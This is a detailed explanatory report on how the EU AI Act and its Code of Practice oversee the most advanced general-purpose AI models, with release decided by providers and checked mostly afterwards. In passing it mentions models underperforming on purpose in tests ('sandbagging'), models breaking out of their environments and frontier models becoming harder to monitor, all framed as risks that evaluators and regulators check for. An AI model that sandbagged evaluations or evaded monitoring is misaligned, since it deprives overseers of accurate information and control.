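# Supervision without pre-release approval: how the EU AI Act oversees the most advanced AI models

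## What the AI Act requires, and why there is no licence before release

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions begin to apply in stages through August 2028. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models on which many such products run and places extra duties on the companies that build the most advanced ones.

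Those companies must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about such a model and must assess and reduce its risks, but they do not need anyone's permission to release it. The Commission supervises them through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. This is ex post supervision, in which the authority checks and corrects mostly after release. Under the alternative, pre-release approval or licensing, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it.

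### Models, providers and the AI Office

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a proxy. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

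A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far, or whose reach gives it a comparable impact. The set of models that qualify therefore changes as the field advances. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and the number of companies then developing these models at "a handful". The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below it, for instance because the model has very many users or access to powerful tools. The category is meant to address large-scale harms, which the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing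 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The provider is the company, public body or individual that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider's location and the model's price make no difference, so a Californian company that gives its model away to European customers as part of its business has the same duties as a French one that charges for it. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model (train it further for their own purposes) can also become providers, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification makes them one.

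"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company that builds a model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has also placed the model on the market, even if outsiders cannot access the model directly. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not extend to systemic-risk models. "Release" is close enough for most purposes, although a model can be on the market in the legal sense without a public launch.

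Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise Chapter V and instructs it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Legally the two are the same body, because every reference to the AI Office means the Commission under the definitions in *Article 3*, a copy of the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but when they find a problem with a general-purpose model, they can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

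### When a duty starts and when someone checks it

For systemic-risk models, the Act's duties bind the provider long before an authority checks whether the provider has met them. People who discuss the Act often confuse these two points in time.

Article 2(8) generally exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a product goes on the market, but several duties in Chapter V cover that period. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Because companies reserve the computing power for a large training run in advance, the Commission expects them to know before training is complete whether they will cross the threshold. Providers must also document how they trained and tested the model, and assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from its development as well as from its use.

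Once a provider publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make it work), anyone can copy them and remove its safeguards. The Commission concludes that providers of systemic-risk models "may need to" assess and mitigate the risks before an open release. This understates the need, since much of that work is impossible afterwards.

The Act does not set a time before release for the Commission to examine a systemic-risk model, or require the provider to wait for a response. The notification rule allows a provider that has met its other duties to release the model the day after it notifies the Commission. The AI Office expects discussions with providers to start early in development, and it may learn a good deal from them, but they do not delay a release. A provider can therefore break the law before release and face no official questions about it until the model has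 been in use for months.

### Licence, notification, conformity assessment, self-assessment

"Checks before sale" can refer to several quite different arrangements. Four of them matter here.

| Arrangement | What the company does before sale | Who decides whether the product goes on sale | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Applies, hands over evidence and waits | A public authority | A new medicine, which needs a marketing authorisation in the EU |
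| Notification | Tells an authority certain facts | The company | A provider informing the Commission that its model will pass 10^25 training operations |
| Conformity assessment | Shows, through a procedure laid down in law, that the product meets a list of legal requirements | The company, unless the law demands an outside body's agreement | A face-recognition system that identifies people at a distance |
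| Self-assessment | Examines the risks itself and judges whether they are acceptable | The company | A provider's assessment of the systemic risks of its own model |

The Act uses the last three. It reserves conformity assessment, which must take place before sale, for high-risk AI systems. This category covers sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out that the provider carries out the assessment by "internal control", with no outside body involved. The provider may need a notified body only in biometrics. A notified body is an organisation independent of the provider that a national authority has designated to examine products. The provider must use one if there are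 no official technical standards to follow, or if it has not followed them in full. Otherwise it can choose between internal control and a notified body. High-risk AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure set by the legislation for that product.

General-purpose AI models need no conformity assessment, either by the provider or by anyone else. The Act defines conformity assessment only in relation to the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider of a hiring tool must complete a formal procedure before selling it, and must affix a CE marking, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. The provider of the most capable model in the world has serious duties but no such procedure to complete. The hiring tool's procedure is not a licence, however, because its provider decides that the product is ready, just as the model's provider does.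 The notified body is the nearest thing in the Act to a licensing authority, because where the law requires its agreement, the provider cannot sell without it.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, made the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market, where the same company, or group of companies, makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. This applies only to systems, and only where the Act already requires an outside body to assess them, which in practice mostly means biometrics. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies. A company could therefore need a certificate for a face-recognition product but not for the model that powers it.

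The Commission can also extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven high-risk areas through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It has no equivalent power over models. Its delegated powers in Chapter V cover matters such as thresholds, designation criteria and documentation, so pre-release approval for models would require a new law.

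### How the negotiators arrived at two tiers

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use, which works poorly for a model with many different uses. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised the EU's legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

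The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a new Article 4b on general-purpose AI *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The European Parliament wanted an Article 28b on "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large general-purpose models. Parliament's version wrote the requirements directly into the law and would have applied them to a model before anyone built it into a product.

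In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) presented the compromise to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. A trilogue is a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The compromise divided models into two tiers. Providers of all general-purpose models would have limited obligations, chiefly documentation, model evaluation and respect for copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers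 in both tiers could show compliance by following a code of practice. This gave the Parliament binding duties on models in the law, while giving the three governments codes as the ordinary way to meet those duties. The same note proposed the AI Office, on the ground that rules for models needed more centralised oversight than national authorities could provide.

The final Act keeps this structure, but several details moved between the November draft and the law:

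- The draft presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 training operations. The Act sets the line ten times lower.
- The draft would also have classified a model as systemic because of its reach, which it presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the Act, user numbers are one of several criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model.
- Model evaluation was a duty for every provider in the draft. In the Act it applies only to systemic-risk models.
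- The draft's two-week period for notification began when a model met the criteria. Under the Act it can begin earlier, as soon as the provider knows that the model will meet the compute threshold.
- The draft covered systemic risks from placing a model on the market and from using it. The Act adds risks from development.

The last two changes pull the provider's duties forward, to before release. Neither gives the Commission a say over the release.

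Neither the Council's text, nor the Parliament's, nor the compromise required a licence for models. The dispute in 2023 was over whether the law should bind model developers directly at all, and a licence would have gone further than even the Parliament was asking. That seems a better explanation for its absence than that lawmakers considered the idea and rejected it.

### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

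| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including systemic-risk models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate those providers, order measures and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
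| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The one-year gap between the duties and the powers to enforce them comes from Article 113. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists Chapter V among the parts that apply from August 2025. It excepts the article on fines for model providers and does not list the section with the Commission's other powers over them, so both apply from the Act's general starting date a year later. The Future of Life Institute, in an overview of enforcement, calls the year an adjustment period. During that year, providers had binding duties but the Commission could not compel them to comply. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the next day it announced that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules.

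Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, while models released on or after that date must comply from the start. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the recent amendments left the 2027 deadline unchanged.

Those amendments are the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk requirements would have applied. Legislators postponed those requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states.

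Neither problem affects the model rules as much, because they have a single supervisor and a Code of Practice that providers can already follow. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union did not change the dates for these rules, and they changed only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, but it still assesses whether the code is adequate, and providers can still rely on a code it finds adequate. The Omnibus also added a sentence to Article 64 entitling the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement, but did not specify an amount.

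## What a provider must do before release

Three texts guide a provider's work before release, but only the Act is law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice is voluntary, yet it contains nearly all the deadlines. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

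Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A signatory notifies the Commission, adopts a safety framework, assesses and tests the model, decides whether to go ahead, and reports its reasons. These steps overlap, and several are due while the model is still in training.

### Notifying the Commission

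Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notification period nearly always starts when the provider learns that its model will meet the compute threshold, not when the model meets it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking compute, because any later training of the same model adds to the total.

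The notification can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and includes the provider's method for estimating it. It does not have to cover what the model can do or how dangerous it might be.

Providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data by other models, unless those data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation. A distilled model may therefore be more capable than its compute total suggests. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only after finding out about it.

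For a language model, the arithmetic is simple. The European Commission's guidelines give this approximation for large dense models, in which every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) works on every token (a word or piece of a word):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. The guidelines give no separate formula for these models, but their general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, gives about the same result as the formula above if N is the number of active parameters.

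Take a company that plans a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, and even the low end, about 2.5 × 10^25, is well above the threshold. The margin matters more for smaller models. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith, the true figure could be just over 10^25.

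Providers can also calculate the computation used from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the company achieves. The guidelines' example for the H100, a common AI chip, assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the company in the example would need about 9,400 chips for 90 days.

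At a steady pace, the 90-day run adds 4 × 10^23 operations a day and crosses the threshold on day 25. The two weeks for notification start earlier, because the company knew the total when it planned the run. If it settled the plan ten days before training began, the notification is due by day 4, whereas counting from the day the run crosses the threshold would give it until day 39.

#### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

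A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. It will usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It cannot cite safeguards as grounds for an exception. The Commission considers that a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses systemic risk, and that the safeguards are how the provider manages that risk.

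The argument does not suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider has to prepare to comply even if it expects the Commission to agree. If the Commission does agree, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Many providers may use this route. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or create a fast, reliable way to contest it. The company in the example might have a reasonable case if the leading models used far more than 3.6 × 10^25 operations, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

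#### One model, several launches

According to the European Commission's FAQ, all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run count as the same model, even if the provider markets a version under a new name. The provider therefore does not need to notify the Commission of each version separately.

The same reading affects the transition period. A version launched today may derive from a model old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders usually cannot tell, because companies rarely disclose which training run a product came from. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models must comply now and to document their reasoning.

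#### How notification can fail

A provider can fail to notify the Commission, notify it late or undercount the computing power used in training. Outsiders can redo the calculation when a company publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, as the Commission did for several small models in an annex to its guidelines. For closed models, they have to guess. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. If an obviously advanced model were missing from the list, that would be a clue that its provider had failed to notify or had undercounted, though it could also mean that the provider had persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether a notification was late, because only the company and the Commission know when it arrived. According to its guidelines, the Commission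 can fine a provider for failing to notify, and the Future of Life Institute also thinks it highly plausible that it can.

### The safety framework

A safety framework is a company's standing plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous and what to do about it. Under the Code, it describes:

- the points during and after training at which the company will run quick tests, for instance after a set amount of compute
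- the risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and how the company uses them to judge whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards that each tier would require
- when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- who in the company is responsible for the risks, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed

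A tier for biological risk might be "gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen". For each risk, the company must define at least one tier above the model's present level, so that it decides in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model.

The company must confirm the framework, meaning approve it under its own procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The two-week limit falls earlier only if release comes less than six weeks after notification. After confirming the framework, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office does not need to approve it.

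The company writes its own tiers and can set them too high or word them so loosely that no result would count as reaching them. It can also write a good framework and ignore it. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information.

Outsiders can compare such a summary with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote this example for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the Code's third draft measure by measure and collects matching passages from AI companies' public documents. This method can show that a company has left something out, but not whether the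 company follows what it wrote. Under the Code, the company itself checks whether it does, at least once every 12 months after release, and records any departures.

### Finding the risks and testing for them

*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's text, sets out the provider's duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks. The Act largely leaves open how to do this, and the Code provides the detail.

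Every signatory must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, such as major accidents or the concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a single word, such as "moderate".

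The Code sets stricter requirements for the tests. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because the testers gave it poor tools. Testers must therefore work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and where appropriate they get a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also use techniques that reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose, known as "sandbagging". For most risks and methods, the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for preparing, running and analysing the tests.

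The provider then applies safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give access to vetted users first. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. The Code's minimum includes protection against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend much more, and the provider decides whether it expects to face one. The security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

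The most likely failure is a test that finds no danger because the testers did not try hard enough. Outsiders may discover this after release by getting the model to do something its provider thought it could not do. The Code helps them by requiring signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, including its least protected version, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Signatories also normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

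### When outsiders must test before release

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model before release, as part of the full risk assessment. "Independent" means the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company does not control the evaluator's conclusions. The Code allows two exceptions.

One exception applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. It makes this comparison itself and justifies it in the Model Report.

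The choice of reference model is a weak point. A company can use a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment. It can also use one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, if the company knows that model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside testing because its new model resembles an old one that no outsider ever tested.

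The other exception applies if the company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. One example in the Code of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then release the model without outside tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies may use this exception often at first. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement.

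Even when outside evaluators test the model, they cannot block its release. The company must describe whether and how their findings influenced its release decision, and include their reports in the Model Report where confidentiality agreements allow. A named evaluator that publishes its own findings is a good sign for the public. Without one, the public may not learn whether the company used an exception or broke the rule, because the company's explanation goes to the AI Office.

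### The decision and the Model Report

The company now applies its criteria for acceptable risk, adding a safety margin in case its tests are weak, its safeguards fail or the model later improves. Under the Code, it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict access or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The rule also covers further development and the company's own use of the model, so in principle a bad result can stop training as well as a launch.

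A company under commercial pressure might change its criteria instead of its model. The Code allows updates to the framework, but each needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Code is unclear on whether the two-week limit before release also applies to updates. If it does not, a company could loosen a criterion on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and inform the AI Office the following Monday. Outsiders can compare successive public summaries, but employees would notice a loosened criterion sooner. The experts behind the chapter considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers inadequate and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

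The Model Report sets out the decision and the evidence for it. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also contains the results of all relevant tests, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each, the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's plans for the model over the next six months.

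The report is due by the time of release. A signatory can send it up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It need not include the test results, the examples, the description of the safeguards or the outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office can therefore have the company's reasons for up to three weeks before it gets most of the evidence needed to check them.

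The extension applies only to sending the report. The company must still complete the full assessment before release, so it has the test results at launch. It could send them then in rough form, and there seems to be no safety reason to let it wait.

If the company changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its original reasons, for example through further training or access to new tools, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. It has five business days from confirming the update to send it, and the 15-day extension is also available. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

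The public will rarely know if a Model Report is thin, selective or late. Companies publish a summary of it on the same limited terms as for the framework. If no summary appears, outsiders can at least ask why.

### One model's calendar

Suppose the company in the example releases its model on day 180, after three months of further training and testing. The table shows the latest date the rules allow for each step. Day 0 is the start of pre-training, and five business days are treated as one week.

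| Day | What happens or falls due | Does the AI Office hold it on release day? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | The company settles its plan and estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Yes, through the notification |
| 4 | Notification | Yes |
| 25 | Training passes 10^25 operations | No new document due |
| 32 | The company confirms its framework | Yes, through the copy due on day 39 |
| 39 | Unredacted copy of the framework | Yes |
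| 90 | Pre-training ends | No document due |
| 124 | Public call for outside evaluators, if the call and the tests take 20 business days each | No |
| 152 | Outside tests begin | Results only if the full Model Report is in |
| 180 | Release, with the risk assessment complete | Full Model Report, or an interim report with the reasons for release |
| 201 | Full Model Report, if the company uses the extension | No |
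| About 363 | First six-monthly update, if the model is still among the company's most capable | No |

The framework's other deadline, two weeks before release, would fall on day 166 and makes no difference here. By day 180 the company must also have its technical documentation ready, but the AI Office receives it only if it asks. A company from outside the EU must also have appointed an authorised representative in the EU by then.

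On this calendar, the AI Office knows about the model for 176 days before release and has the framework for 141 of them. But the Code does not entitle it to any test results until day 201 unless it requests them, though the company may volunteer some earlier in the informal talks that the AI Office encourages.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider can refuse to sign the Code or opt out of some of its chapters, but the Act's duties still apply. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

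Such a provider must tell the AI Office what measures it takes and explain why they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, so even companies that reject the Code are measured against it. The Commission also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

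Signing the Code gives a provider a simpler way to show that it has met its duties, but does not prove that it has. Only following harmonised standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may also count their commitments in their favour if it sets a fine.

The larger difference is in the timetable. Article 52 sets a deadline for notification, but only the Code sets deadlines for the framework and the Model Report. If the company in the example had not signed, the notification would be the only document in the table that the AI Office could count on having by day 180. The AI Office would have to request further information from companies that had not signed, which are the ones whose methods it knows least about.

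### The company as its own judge

The main objection to these arrangements is that the provider judges its own risk by criteria it chose. It sets the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous, picks the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, and it loses money if it decides that the result is not. The Code allows the provider to state its risk estimate simply as "moderate", requires only an "appropriate" safety margin, and allows the provider to decide in the first instance whether an exception to outside testing applies. A provider can benefit from this discretion without lying, by resolving each doubtful point in its own favour.

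The Code tries to limit the conflict of interest inside the company. A signatory can meet the Code's requirements by, for example, having a board committee oversee the risks and making an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring them. This helps, but the committee and the executive still work for a company that wants to release the model.

Written criteria can be checked and enforced. A company that has committed in advance to measurable tiers cannot easily reinterpret a bad result, and if it changes a tier, the changelog shows when and why. The AI Office can also compare companies' frameworks. If one company sets its limit for help with biological weapons far above everyone else's, the AI Office can ask why. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" frameworks and tests, so companies are under pressure to match the best practice in the industry.

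This reply is convincing when a company breaks its own rules. If the framework forbids release above a certain tier and tests put the model above that tier, the AI Office can establish the breach from the company's own documents. The reply is much weaker when the rules are lax, because the AI Office would then have to show that the company's criteria do not meet the Act's general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Experts disagree on the questions involved, and the company knows its model best.

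Someone has to read the documents, repeat some of the tests and argue with the company's specialists. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

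## What the Commission can do before a model is released

Accounts of what the Commission can do before a model is released contradict each other. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that the Act has no pre-market authorisation for systemic-risk models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported the day after the Commission's powers took effect that it can evaluate models before release. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions a mandatory evaluation before a model goes on the EU market, but this refers to the provider's tests of its own model. The AI Office does not have to see the results before release.

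The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, but the Commission can act before release. While a model is still in training, it can receive a notification, designate the model, hold talks and ask questions. Since the summer of 2026, it has also had a regulation under which it could try to stop a release, though lawyers and industry dispute how much of this a court would uphold.

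### Notification, talks and questions

The AI Office learns from the notification that a large model is coming. If a provider does not notify the AI Office and the European Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can still designate the model under Article 52. Designation confirms that the extra duties apply but does not delay the release.

Informal talks can start at any time. A company can describe its planned tests and hear objections while changes are still easy to make, and it can end the talks whenever it likes. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so this is the companies' view of supervision.

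The Act also provides for a more formal exchange, called a structured dialogue. The AI Office may open one before it demands information or access to a model, or requests a corrective measure. Under Article 92, the dialogue before an access request covers the provider's internal testing and safeguards, which an authority would most want to know about before a release. The text does not require the AI Office to wait until the model is released, but a provider faces no fine for giving uninformative answers in a dialogue.

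During a dialogue with the Commission, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding by decision under Article 93 of the AI Act. A company could in principle promise to release a model only to vetted users, and the Commission could then make that promise binding.

An information request is harder to ignore, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading answers. Article 91 covers the documentation that the Act requires and anything else necessary to assess compliance. It doesn't require the model to be on the market, but the request must go to a "provider", which the Act defines as a company that places a model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already providers because of their older models, so the Commission can argue that it may ask how they are developing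 the next one. A start-up training its first model could reply that it is not a provider yet. Article 52 weakens that reply, because it can require the "relevant provider" to notify the Commission of a model that has not yet crossed the compute threshold or reached customers.

The Commission is already asking about the period before release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), it used its first requests to ask, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

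It is less clear whether the Commission may test an unreleased model against the company's will. Article 92 refers to the "model concerned" but does not specify whether it must be on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office may do while a company is still testing a model. Stan's statement that the Commission can evaluate models before release is therefore one possible reading of the Act.

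### An order to stop a release

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of detailed rules for carrying out an existing law. Most of it is procedure, such as how the Commission picks outside experts and how long a company has to answer its findings. But Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

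The Commission can give such an order before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. Read literally, the rule allows the order only before then, which is odd because the evidence would usually be stronger once a case is under way.

The situation must be urgent, but the regulation does not define urgency. A launch planned for next week would probably qualify if the ordinary procedure could not finish in time. However, the AI Office would have to know about the launch, and the Act does not require companies to announce a release date.

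The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, "safety requirements" or any other public interest that the Act covers, but the damage need not have happened yet. A model that helped people build biological weapons or attack hospitals' computers would easily meet this condition. The power covers every general-purpose AI model, including those below the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that at first sight shows that the provider has broken the Act. This is the hardest condition to meet before release. If a provider has met all its duties, Article 5(3) does not apply, even if the model seems dangerous. A breach of the Code of Practice is not enough by itself, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to show that, in breaching the Code, the provider also failed to do what the Act requires.

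If the conditions are met, the Commission can choose what to order. The word "including" allows milder orders than blocking the release entirely, such as restricting access to vetted users or holding the launch until outside evaluators have finished. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an order and no date by which proceedings must follow, though a court would probably not accept a provisional order that went on indefinitely.

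Article 101 of the AI Act lists the grounds for fining a provider, and ignoring an interim measure is not among them. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying infringement. It could also request the same restriction under Article 93 and fine the provider for not complying.

The company in the earlier example plans to release its model on day 180. On day 170, an employee sends the AI Office internal test results showing that the model gives substantial help with a known pathogen, and a draft risk assessment that omits those results. The AI Office already has the company's notification and safety framework. With the employee's documents, the Commission could make a prima facie finding that the company had not properly assessed a systemic risk. The case would also be urgent, with release ten days away, so the Commission could order the company to hold back the model.

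If the employee says nothing, the AI Office won't have the test results it needs as a basis for a finding, and the model will be released on day 180.

Under a licensing system, the model in both versions of the story would stay off the market until an authority had examined it. Under Article 5(3), the Commission "may" act, but it does not have to examine any model. The provider does not have to apply or wait, and it is up to the Commission to find a breach. A provider whose release goes ahead cannot claim that the Commission cleared the model, because the Commission may not have examined it.

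### What a provider can breach before release

Since Article 5(3) depends on an infringement, it matters which duties a provider can break while its model is still in the building.

| Duty | Can a provider breach it before release? |
| --- | --- |
| Notify the Commission | Yes. The two weeks usually run out early in training |
| Assess and reduce risks that stem from development | Yes, unless the research exemption covers the work |
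| Protect the model against cyberattack and theft | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Report serious incidents | Disputed, if the incident happens during testing |
| Evaluate the model | Hard to show, because the company can say it has not finished |
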